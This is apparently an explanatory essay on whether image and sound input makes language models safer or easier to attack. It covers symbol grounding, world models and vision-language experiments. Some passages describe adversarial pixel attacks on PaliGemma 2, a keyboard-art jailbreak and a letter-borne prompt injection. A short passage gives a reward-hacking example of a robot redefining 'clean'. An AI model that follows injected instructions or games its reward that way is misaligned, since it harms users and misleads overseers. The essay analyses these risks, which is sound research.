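# Whether perceptual grounding makes language models more robust or more open to attack

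## What grounding and robustness mean

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and many now also take images and sound as input. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a model trained only on text cannot keep a stable picture of the world, and that learning from images and sound would make it safer. Security researchers who attack these models report that each added modality (type of input) gives an attacker another way to attack the model.

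Perceptual grounding could make language models both more robust and more open to attack, because researchers use "grounding" and "robustness" to mean several different things. A finding about one kind of grounding or robustness often doesn't apply to another.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer program could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. They would look up one string of characters and find only other strings, and could continue forever without learning that one of the strings stands for horses. Codebreakers do sometimes work out a dead language from text, but Harnad attributed this to their already having a language and a lifetime's experience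 of the world, both of which a program that only manipulates symbols lacks.

Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A system learns which features distinguish horses from the things it might confuse with them, and it attaches the name "horse" to those features. Once it has done the same for stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Most words therefore don't have to be learned through the senses, provided that enough of the words used to define them are. Harnad also denied that connecting a camera would be enough. The hard part is picking out the things that the symbols refer to, and a camera image of a horse does not by itself refer to the horse.

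The programs Harnad discussed used symbols, whereas language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that much the same problem arises for vectors, and that people confuse it with other problems because they use "grounding" in five senses. Referential grounding is the relation that makes an internal state about a particular thing in the world, as a thought can be about Paris. Sensorimotor grounding links a word such as "football" to sensory representations within the same system, like the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. The other three senses are a word's links to other words, the common ground that two speakers build in conversation, and links to facts in a database.

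They think that only referential grounding bears on meaning and that sensorimotor grounding does not supply it. Sensorimotor grounding links one internal representation to another but doesn't explain how the sensory representation came to be about anything. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They think some text-only models may already have it, especially after training on people's ratings of their answers, because such training gives a model the right sort of causal history with the world.

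Harnad answered part of this by arguing that the connection between a horse, its projection on a sensor and a learned horse-detector is causal, so there is no further puzzle about how they connect. The remaining dispute is therefore whether a causal link plus reliable sorting is enough for a state to be *about* horses. That depends on one's theory of representation, and experiments on attack resistance won't settle it. The safety question can be studied without settling it. For that purpose, perceptual grounding means tying a model's words and internal states to the world through sensory input, whether or not the model also has referential grounding.

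### Images in training, images at hand, and action

Perceptual grounding can mean different things. A model may have learned from images but receive a question as text alone. It may receive an image with the question. Or it may act in a physical or simulated world and get feedback on the results.

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) treat perception and action as separate steps on a scale that runs from a small collection of texts up to social life. They expected a system with endless hours of video to learn from to do better than any text-only system on questions such as whether a car will fit through a tunnel, since people seldom write down what everyone can see. They expected the same system to fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee, because it has never thrown a plate and cannot test a guess by trying it.

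The frisbee question is no longer a good test, because somebody has surely written about throwing paper plates and a model could get the answer from that text. The distinction between acting and watching still holds, though. A system that acts can discover its mistakes by trying things, while one that only watches depends on seeing a video that happens to show it was wrong.

The tunnel question also mixes up what a model learns in training with what it is given when asked. A model can learn about cars and tunnels in general from training images, but to judge whether a particular car fits a particular tunnel, it needs a picture or measurements at the time of the question. A model that learned from images but accepts only text in use has no image input to attack, although someone could still tamper with its training data. It might also keep whatever benefit the images brought. Anyone who says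 that "vision" helps or harms safety has to specify whether they mean training on images, accepting them as input, or both.

Computer-vision papers use "visual grounding" in another sense, to name a task in which a system receives a phrase such as "the dog on the left" and has to point at the object or draw a box around it. A high score shows that the system can locate things in pictures, but it isn't evidence that the system has a stable representation of the world, let alone that it is safe.

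### How an image or a sound reaches a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. To take in an image, it needs an encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes how this works in PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that takes both images and text. An encoder named SigLIP converts the image into vectors, and a projection step puts these into the form that the language model, Gemma 2, accepts. Gemma 2 then processes the resulting image tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence.

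Sound goes in the same way, with an encoder that turns a waveform into vectors. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the general scheme in three lines:

- Each input Xᵢ passes through its own encoder: Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ).
- A fusion function combines the results: Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ).
- A decoder produces the output: Y = g(Z).

Fusion can be as simple as laying the vectors end to end, as in PaliGemma 2, or it can involve layers in which one modality affects how the model weighs another. Either way, the picture and the user's words end up in the same computation. Nothing in the vectors makes the model treat the words as a request and the picture only as evidence, so it has to learn to do this in training.

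VLMs can learn from pairs of images and captions, with training that moves the vectors for an image and its caption closer together in a shared space. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this is learning from co-occurrence across two modalities, just as text-only models learn which words appear together. This is a reason to doubt that images bring a wholly different kind of learning, though they may still bring different information.

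Developers build such models in two ways. In vision-language adaptation, they take an existing language model, attach an image encoder and train further, as with PaliGemma 2. In native multimodal training, they train one model from scratch on text and images together.

The choice between adapting a text-trained model and training one on text and images together affects what an experiment can prove. An adapted model learned most of its information about the world from text before it saw any images, so a disappointing result with one is weak evidence that images don't help in general. Adaptation does allow a clean comparison, since researchers can test the same language model before and after. With native training, images can shape the model's concepts from the start, but a fair comparison requires a second model trained on the same text without the images, which is expensive.

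### Four kinds of robustness

Robust against what? At least four answers are in play.

1. Stable knowledge of the world. A model answers that a glass pushed off a table will fall, and it gives the same answer when the question comes in other words or at the end of a long conversation.
2. Tolerance of noise and unfamiliar conditions. It gets the total right from a crumpled receipt that someone photographed in a dark restaurant.
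3. Resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Someone has put stickers on a stop sign to fool it, and it still identifies a stop sign.
4. Keeping to safety training and to the user's instructions. It refuses to help with a bomb. And when a user asks for a summary of a letter, and the letter contains a line telling any AI to forward the user's contacts, it summarises the letter and forwards nothing.

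*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an experiment in which researchers made a vision classifier misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

Tolerating noise doesn't show that a model can resist deliberate alteration, although the two look alike and people often infer one from the other. Noise such as bad light isn't aimed at causing errors, whereas an attacker searches for the one change that will cause one, so a model can handle a thousand random smudges and still fail on one that an attacker chose.

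Improving a model in one respect can also make it worse in another. The best-documented case is adversarial training, in which developers add altered inputs, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data. The model then resists such inputs better, but Vassilev and colleagues say it usually becomes less accurate on unaltered ones, and they call this trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent. The evidence comes largely from image classifiers, not from language models with vision. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is also not quite any of the four kinds above, though it is close to the everyday competence that one would want perception to improve.

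Their taxonomy contains a second case that fits better. Researchers found that a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word in plain English but complied when the word was drawn with keyboard characters. It could comply only because it could read the drawing. The ability to handle unfamiliar input would ordinarily count as an improvement, but it created a vulnerability because safety training had not kept up with it.

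A vision-language model (VLM) can retain what it has learned about an object and still give the wrong answer when an image of that object is altered. PaliGemma 2 was given a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, and it answered "stop". After NVIDIA slightly altered the pixels, it answered "go", although its weights, and so what it had learned about red lights, had not changed. NVIDIA used the same method to make the model answer "eject", which no designer of a traffic system would have planned for. Unlike a two-label classifier, which has only one wrong answer available, a VLM can be wrong in as many ways as it has tokens.

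The argument that grounding makes models safer relies mostly on stable knowledge of the world, while attack papers measure how well models resist altered inputs and how well their safety training holds. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two camps comes from this difference in what they mean by robustness.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example, such as the doctored traffic light, is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker replaces an input X with X + δ and keeps the size of the change within a small limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice and still cause an error, because many tiny shifts in pixel values can add up inside the network.

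A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or a photograph, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, as in the letter example, where the forwarded contacts would belong to a user who had done nothing wrong.

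A single altered picture can be both an "adversarial example" and a "jailbreak", because the first term describes how someone made the input and the second describes what it achieves.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights. Without that access, the attack is black-box, and the attacker can typically only send inputs and see the outputs. White-box results show the worst case. The traffic-light result is white-box, and NVIDIA adds that a simple version confined to a patch, like a sticker, would probably fail in the street because it has to be placed almost perfectly. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 web-page images on which a commercial phishing detector was unsure. The study found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

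Transfer connects the two settings. An attack transfers if it was built on one model and succeeds on another, so an attacker can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. Several studies trace transfer to different networks drawing partly the same boundaries between categories. Attacks do not always transfer, and how well they do depends on both models.

Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. This rate depends on which requests they tested, how many tries they counted as one attempt, and who or what judged the answers. Rates from two papers are therefore rarely comparable unless the same team ran both tests in the same way.

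The literature also covers images and video far more than sound. Of the 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, so claims about sound rest on much less evidence. Thirty-six of the 65 assume black-box access. Jain and colleagues conclude that multimodal models have a larger attack surface than text-only ones, which is true almost by definition because each added type of input is another place to attack. A count of attack papers cannot show that the models are less safe overall, since failed attacks are rarely published. Vassilev and colleagues list the question as an open challenge, citing some evidence that several modalities give a model a degree of resilience and other evidence that attackers can target all the modalities at once.

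## The argument that grounding makes models safer

The claim that perceptual grounding makes language models safer rests on four premises:

1. A model trained only on text knows only what people have written.
2. Nothing in the world corrects its errors.
3. Perception would supply the correction.
4. A model with a corrected world model (an internal representation of how things are and how they change) behaves more safely.

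The argument needs all four steps. If text already holds enough about the world, perception adds little. If an accurate world model doesn't improve behaviour, the source of its accuracy doesn't matter for safety. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether text is enough, but the step from an accurate world model to safe behaviour is weaker, and the safety claim depends on it.

### What text leaves out

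A text-trained model can learn only from what people have written, but that is a large amount of text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between castaways on two islands, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in their place. They expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions.

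Colour is a harder case, since nobody can see it in a text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI model, a few colour names with the numeric codes that produce those colours on a screen. The model then did well at giving codes for other colour names. Text evidently preserves a good deal about how colours relate to one another, even if it leaves out how they look.

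Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, thinks text leaves out far more than it includes. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) estimates that a large language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying roughly a byte per second. The child has therefore taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, more than the model.

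The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gets. What a person sees changes little from one second to the next, and LeCun himself argues that a good system should discard most of what a camera records because nobody can predict it. Children who are blind from birth get almost none of that visual data but still learn that a dropped cup falls. They can feel the cup and drop it themselves, which suggests that acting on things matters more than the volume of visual data.

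The philosopher David Chalmers sets a narrower limit on what text can teach. *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023) starts from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which a man comes into existence floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. Others have added that he could do mathematics and form hypotheses about the outside world.

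In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) draws the same conclusion for AI. A system without senses could think about itself, logic and what the world might be like, but it would at most partly understand redness or how to ride a bike. He adds that inference alone can give such "pure thinkers" thoughts that are true or false.

If Chalmers is right, the missing knowledge matters a lot for some kinds of safety and hardly at all for others. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil needs to know about bodies and heat. But when a chatbot forwards a user's contacts because it followed an instruction in a letter, the cause isn't a lack of sensory knowledge.

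### Whether words need the senses

Some critics of language models make a stronger claim, that a text-trained model's words aren't about the world at all, so that it has no knowledge to correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) they set two conditions for an internal state to be about something:

- The state carries information about that thing through some chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire.
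- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

Selection is required because it makes error possible. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke didn't evolve to signal fire. But some neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so it is an error when one of them fires with no edge in view.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can carry the right information about the world because the people who write their training text live in it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because the testimony they rely on goes back to someone who has handled it. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings, partly for factual accuracy, and this training selects for internal states that help produce true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text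 may sometimes be enough alone. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, because tracking it helps predict the next move.

On this account, even a model that takes in images needs a training history that selects its internal states for the information they carry about the things pictured. Otherwise, it may represent only patterns of pixels. Having a language model issue a robot's commands also doesn't ground the model if a separate system controls all the movement and the language model learns nothing from the results.

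They develop the argument with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world, as a language model does. They concede that the recordings would contain far more information about causes and physical structure than text or captioned pictures do. That concession matters more for safety than their conclusion about meaning, since the extra information could improve a model's predictions whether or not its words already refer to things.

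Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, compares text to light. Light is a perceptual signal because a creature with the right receptors can perceive the world through it. Yetman argues that human text also carries enough information about the world to be such a signal, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. Yetman accepts that this doesn't show the models perceive anything, but if the argument is right, they can ground their symbols without images. The comparison is less comforting for safety, because people compose text and can lie in it. Light reflected from an apple isn't intended to persuade anyone, although a doctored photograph of the apple may be.

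Harnad (2023) thinks all this misses what he meant by grounding. His reply, *Vector Grounding?*, mainly addresses the abstract of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, since he had only skimmed the rest. His later research on dictionaries found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others, but someone has to learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they name. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they already have enough words learned through their own experience.

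This is a good answer to the uranium example. Someone who reads about uranium already knows what "metal" and "heavy" mean from having picked things up, but a text-only model has learned no words that way.

But Harnad's view gives little support for trying to ground a model by attaching a camera. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he says that a learner has to do things with objects, make mistakes and learn from being corrected. He calls the performance of language models cheating because they draw on an enormous amount of text by people whose own words are grounded. He also allows that an ungrounded model can teach new words to a person whose vocabulary is already grounded, so even on his view a model can be useful without being grounded.

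Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts five standard positions in the disagreement over meaning. They differ over what sort of meaning is in question and whether training on feedback changes anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the problem is about referential grounding, but considers it unsolved.

The two camps are closer on what would make a difference in practice than their conclusions suggest. Harnad wants trial and error with real objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière single out recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and the robot's own movements together, so that training favours internal states that help the robot succeed. Both accounts emphasise feedback from success and failure, which a picture alone doesn't provide.

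### Where correction comes from

While a language model is learning to predict text, training compares its predictions only with the next word, not with the world. If the writer was mistaken, the model learns the mistake.

This is much less true of the systems people now use. Developers train them on human ratings, and many can search for documents or run the code they write. When a program fails to compile, the model gets an answer that no writer supplied. Ratings are a weaker correction because they record what people approve of, which includes flattery.

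The AI safety researcher David Manheim accepts that tools of this kind tie models more closely to reality, but his version of the safety argument, the most careful one, focuses on the grounding that models still lack. He compares a basic language model to someone in a hall of mirrors, who sees the world only as reflected in what people chose to write down, including fiction and forum posts. He argues that systems that differ about what is real can't cooperate, and that people can't align them.

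His example is Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly killers. In one game between language models, the first comment was a proposal to look back at the previous day, although there hadn't been one. The second comment described a made-up previous day, and the villagers soon lost.

A handful of games is weak evidence, and it gives little support for adding images. The models already had the record of play as text and failed to use it. An image encoder would have given them more evidence without correcting that failure.

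Manheim's worry about what he calls semantic slippage is more serious. If training rewards a model for achieving a goal, changing what the words in its instructions mean may be easier for the model than achieving the goal. Suppose that a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever it reports that the kitchen is "clean". It could learn to clean better, or it could learn to apply "clean" to dirtier kitchens. Something other than words has to fix the meaning of "clean". Manheim thinks that, besides looking at the kitchen, the model needs to act and observe the results, and to get feedback from a community of people.

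This leads Manheim to a dilemma. A model has to act on the world to find out whether its words match it, and those actions have consequences. Developers would like to trust a model before they let it act, but they have no good reason to trust it until it has shown that it understands the world. Human correction has the same problem, because if feedback can improve a model's goals, bad feedback can make them worse. Manheim doesn't think the problem is insoluble, but he thinks developers are connecting models to the world as if they had already solved it.

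The dilemma is less severe when developers can give a model partial access, as they usually can. A model can learn from a compiler on a sealed test machine, where a bad program harms nobody as long as the seal holds, and developers can widen its access as its record improves. But a good record on the test machine is only partial evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, so some risk remains at every step.

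Perception can supply the correction if the model makes a prediction, observes that it was wrong, and changes as a result. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how babies do this. At around eight months, a baby in a highchair will systematically throw its toys on the floor and watch them fall. Once it has learned that things fall, it is fascinated by a helium balloon. LeCun adds that a learner can do this without intervening, just as astronomers check their predictions against the sky even though they can't move the planets. A system that watches video and predicts what comes next could learn in the same way.

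Many vision-language models learn by matching photographs to captions. The photographs provide new information, but the model's errors are judged against captions that people wrote, so part of the correction still comes from human text. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed after release, so a photograph can then improve one answer without improving the model.

### LeCun's claim that world models can be safe by design

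In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for machines that learn world models from sensory input and are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He said the same in Paris in February 2025 (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). AMI Labs now promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

He objects that fine-tuning can't cover everything. He tells Manyika that developers can train a model on the common questions, but there are endless others, and the model may answer those with nonsense. He is talking about wrong answers, but the same reasoning extends to requests that a model should refuse.

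The alternative in LeCun's lecture is a planner, and it works in steps. A perception module turns what the sensors report into an estimate of the current state of the world, s₀. The world model P then predicts what each possible action would lead to:

sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

It applies this repeatedly to get a chain of predicted states. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, which one can write as:

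C(sₙ) + Σₜ G(sₜ)

Here C measures how far the final state is from completing the task, and G is the guardrail cost, which is high for states the designers want to avoid. A robot told to fetch coffee would predict that moving its arm along the shortest path would hit someone's head, find that G is very high for that outcome, and choose another path before moving.

LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which he says go straight from a situation to an action. He told the lecture audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

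The idea is attractive because the guardrail applies when the system acts, including in situations that nobody thought of during training. But somebody still has to specify G, and it has to detect harm from the world model's internal representations. If the costs are added together, designers also have to make G large enough that no gain on the task outweighs it.

So far the evidence concerns planning rather than safety. Language Log reproduces the abstract for V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's line of research that learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version of it planned how robot arms should pick up and place objects in two laboratories, without any data collected there. The abstract reports no tests of guardrails or of how the model handles inputs altered to cause errors. LeCun also has a stake in the outcome,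 because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

Manheim wants a system that acts, lives with the results and answers to other people. LeCun wants one that predicts the consequences of its actions and searches among them. Neither is asking for an image encoder attached to a language model, and LeCun advises researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models at all. He also doubts that developers can get a good world model by cutting video into squares, treating them like words and predicting the next frames, because too much of the detail is unpredictable. This criticism only partly applies to PaliGemma 2, which turns images into tokens but predicts words rather than frames.

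Tests of vision-language models are therefore only a partial test of what either man claims. If adding images leaves a model no safer, that counts heavily against the idea that sensory data helps by itself, but much less against a planner that learns by acting. Good results wouldn't show that LeCun's guardrails work, either. And a design that nobody has attacked is not evidence that the models already in use are safe.

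### From an accurate world model to safe behaviour

If the correction works and a model ends up with an accurate world model, some accidents should become rarer. A kitchen robot that can predict that water will make burning oil flare up has a reason not to pour water on it, as long as the robot also aims not to burn the house down.

That aim has to come from somewhere else. In LeCun's design the guardrails are separate from the world model, and a planner without them would be just as competent at using the same accurate predictions to do harm. Manheim points out that values aren't facts, and that a model can learn what people value only through what people have written. Video of a theft, for example, doesn't show that stealing is wrong.

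An accurate world model doesn't protect against deceptive inputs either. LeCun's planner checks predicted states against its guardrails, but those predictions start from the perception module's output. If an attacker alters an image so that the module detects an empty road, every predicted state can satisfy the rule against hitting people while the car drives towards one. The altered traffic light that fooled PaliGemma 2 caused this kind of failure.

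LeCun's models learn to ignore irrelevant and unpredictable detail, which he says can include noise. This might remove some of the faint pixel changes that attackers rely on. But an attacker can search for changes in the details the model keeps, so researchers would need to attack such a model to find out how much the filtering helps.

A history of real contact with the world doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often "see" a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm harms them far less than missing a real predator. Their perception is grounded by any standard in this debate, but evolution shaped it for survival, which sometimes favors error. A scarecrow can fool crows for a while, even though they have excellent eyesight and a lifetime of trial and error.

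## Experiments on whether images improve a model's knowledge

If images supply information that text leaves out, a model trained on both should do better than one trained on text alone, even on questions without pictures. This is hard to test because photographs in training data usually have captions, so any improvement may be due to the added text.

### Training with the images blanked out

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, found a good way around this problem. They trained pairs of models from scratch on plain text, captioned images and web documents with pictures in them. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received identical blank padding in place of every image's contents. Both models had the same design and read the same text in the same order, and the padding took up exactly as much room as the images, so the only difference was what the images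 showed.

They trained a pair at each of six sizes, the largest with 3 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each token). They then compared the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

gap = (loss with blanks − loss with images) / loss with images

A positive gap means that images helped. On plain text the gap stayed between −0.095% and +0.128% and averaged almost exactly zero. The two kinds of model also had very similar average scores on 15 general language tests. Images therefore had no noticeable effect on how well the models handled ordinary text, which counts against a broad version of the grounding claim.

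On text that came with an image, the models that could see the images did better at every computing budget. Their advantage grew from 3.35% at the smallest budget to 8.09% at the largest, and the fitted trend implies that ten times the computation multiplies it by about 1.8. This is limited evidence for grounding, because a caption is easier to predict when the model can see the picture. The gap combines what a model learned from images in general with what it gets from the accompanying image, and only the general learning could help when the model later reads text alone.

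To test for that kind of learning, Wu and colleagues gave the models 15 sets of spatial problems written entirely in words. The largest image-trained model got 44.25% right, about four points more than its blank-trained counterpart, which got 39.87%. Size made a much larger difference, with blank-trained models rising from 15.10% at the smallest size to 39.87% at the largest. The image-trained models did better at five of the six sizes, but at two of the larger sizes the gap was only about 1.2 points, which could be chance because the researchers trained each model only once.

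The benefit depended on the kind of problem. Averaged over the training of the largest pair, images added 5.2 points on planning how to stack blocks, 3.0 on following routes and 2.9 on locating objects in a described scene. On relative positions, geometry and everyday physical common sense, the average difference was within 0.6 points of zero. The common-sense result is a problem for the grounding argument, because its supporters expect text to leave out how to do ordinary things with ordinary objects. But the test offers two written solutions, and a model can often pick the better one from what it has read. The training images were also still pictures, which do not show objects moving or falling.

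The block problems give a better idea of what the images taught. The model has to write out a complete list of moves that builds a given tower, and a single illegal move counts as failure. The image-trained model succeeded 27.6% of the time, against 21.0% for its blank-trained twin. It produced fewer than half as many plans that obeyed the rules but missed the goal (523 against 1,121). But it broke the rules about twice as often (882 times against 427), in many cases by trying to pick up a block that had another block on top of it. This may be partly because the blank-trained model often stopped too early, which gave it fewer chances to make an illegal move. Still, the image-trained model seems to have become better at working out what the finished tower required than at keeping track of which blocks it could lift.

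A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model has kept track of the scene. In one problem, the largest image-trained model had to follow five moves through a grid of named things, starting from a monkey. It treated a move down as a move right and put several things in the wrong places, but still named the correct destination. Wu and colleagues checked the working behind 27 correct answers from models of all sizes, with and without images. Only 13 had consistent working, and nine contained substantial errors. The sample is small, but for anyone who wants a model with a stable picture of the world, this result matters more than a few points of accuracy.

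### Language models before and after vision training

Most researchers compare a VLM with the language model it was built from, rather than training matched models from scratch. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven such pairs on taxonomic knowledge, meaning knowledge of which categories contain which others, such as that dogs are mammals.

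Researchers turned labelled photographs into written descriptions and tested seven pairs of models, each with a text-only language model and a vision-language model (VLM), on yes/no questions about them. If a description mentioned a dog on a surfboard, they might ask whether the scene contained any dogs, canines or mammals. Each question came with four others that named a wrong category instead, such as fruit, and a model got credit only if it answered all five correctly. Neither model in a pair saw the photograph. The VLM did better in six of the seven pairs.

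Qin and colleagues found little sign that vision training had taught the models more about categories. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Their internal arrangements of concepts also correlated at 0.95 or higher within each pair. The researchers concluded that the VLMs had much the same knowledge as before but were better at applying it to a scene.

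It is less clear that the images caused the improvement. Vision training also gives a model text, often questions and answers about everyday scenes, and practice with those might help by itself. Qin and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models were just recalling answers from training, because most VLMs did little better than chance when the researchers removed the scene descriptions. But the study had no equivalent of Wu and colleagues' blank images. The best evidence that the images mattered is that the VLM Qin and colleagues examined most closely did better on categories whose members look alike. Equines look much alike, for instance, while animals in general don't. Visual similarity predicted the text-only model's accuracy much more weakly. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned something from the images.

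Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They tested 30 models with more than 1,700 questions about what people learn through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and the sense of their own internal state, such as hunger. VLMs did no better than text-only models on these questions or on a test that compared the models' vectors for words. Surprisingly, the models did significantly worse on sight than on the other senses, and they struggled with questions about space.

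Thirty models are a broader sample than seven pairs, but models from different developers differ in size and training text, and those differences can hide a modest effect of vision. The result is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit but weaker evidence against gains as small as those Wu and colleagues measured.

### Whether models use visual structure when they read text

People often picture a scene when they read about one. If vision training taught a language model to do something similar, the training should help most with problems that are easy to solve by sight but tedious to work out from words.

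Singh, He and Linzen (2026) designed such a problem in *A Failure of Imagination*. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, shuffled the order of the lines, and asked models how many of each shape the program would draw. Someone looking at the drawing can answer at a glance, but someone with only the coordinates has to work out which lines join and at what angles.

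Singh and colleagues compared two VLMs, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Mistral's Pixtral, with their text-only counterparts. Both VLMs did well when given the drawing, but when given only the program, they did about as badly as the text-only models, even with worked examples and room to reason step by step. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the shape counts from the models' internal vectors, and found no more visual structure in the VLMs than in the text-only versions.

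Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, seem to find the opposite. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text, did the same for images, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v, scaled to length 1. While the model worked on problems in plain text, they removed that direction from its internal vectors h:

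h ← h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1, this removes the vector's entire component along v. In Chameleon-7B, a model that Meta trained on text and images together, accuracy at following a described route fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy at working out true/false formulas rose by 5.6 points. None of the 101 random directions the researchers tried matched the effect. Removing the direction damaged performance on spatial problems more than on symbolic ones in nine of the ten models tested, and in the tenth the researchers got a similar result only after estimating the direction another way. In one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, though, accuracy on the route problems barely changed, and the drop was on questions about coloured objects instead.

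These experiments show that a model depends on the direction, but they don't show that images made it better, because a model can rely on the direction and still do no better than one that doesn't. To show that the dependence came from training on images, Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design, and found almost no effect. This control is weaker than it looks, because Chameleon learned its internal code through its own training, and LLaMA could hold the same spatial information along a different direction.

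Their Qwen results are more informative. Removing a direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL also damaged spatial reasoning in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, by 18.5 points more than it affected performance on the control problems. Qwen had apparently already learned much of the spatial structure from text, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision training amplified it. If so, the two papers mostly agree about Qwen. Both versions of the model use something like spatial structure when processing text, so removing it can hurt both, but adding vision won't necessarily help the model count shapes.

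### Why the results conflict

Several of these experiments use versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and vision training seems to help, make no difference or do harm depending on the task. The VLM was clearly better than the text-only model at Qin and colleagues' questions about categories, but no better at counting shapes. It was worse at a third task, in which Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026, *Real Images, Worse Judgments*) asked models to rate the concreteness of words on a five-point scale and compared the answers with people's ratings. With no image present, the typical error was 0.984 points for the VLM and 0.745 for the text-only model.

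The researchers used different sizes of Qwen, but the general method of vision training was the same, so differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Developers train VLMs largely on questions about what is in a picture. Asking which animals are in a described scene resembles that training, but asking a model to reconstruct a trapezium from shuffled coordinates doesn't. This suggests that vision training improves skills similar to those it exercises, without giving a model a better general understanding of the physical world.

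Training methods may matter as well. Wu and colleagues found that training on images from the start helped models with text-only spatial problems, while Singh and colleagues found no benefit in models that were given images later. Neither team tested the other's tasks or kind of model, so their results don't establish that native multimodal training works better than vision-language adaptation. Some developers freeze the language model's weights while they attach an image encoder, which preserves its language skills but prevents the images from changing how it processes text.

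Training a model on images and text together doesn't guarantee that knowledge passes between them. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in words. About 6% of the checked details were wrong in the drawings, compared with about 45% in the descriptions. The model drew the poster for the second *Harry Potter* film almost perfectly, but its description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, who isn't on the poster.

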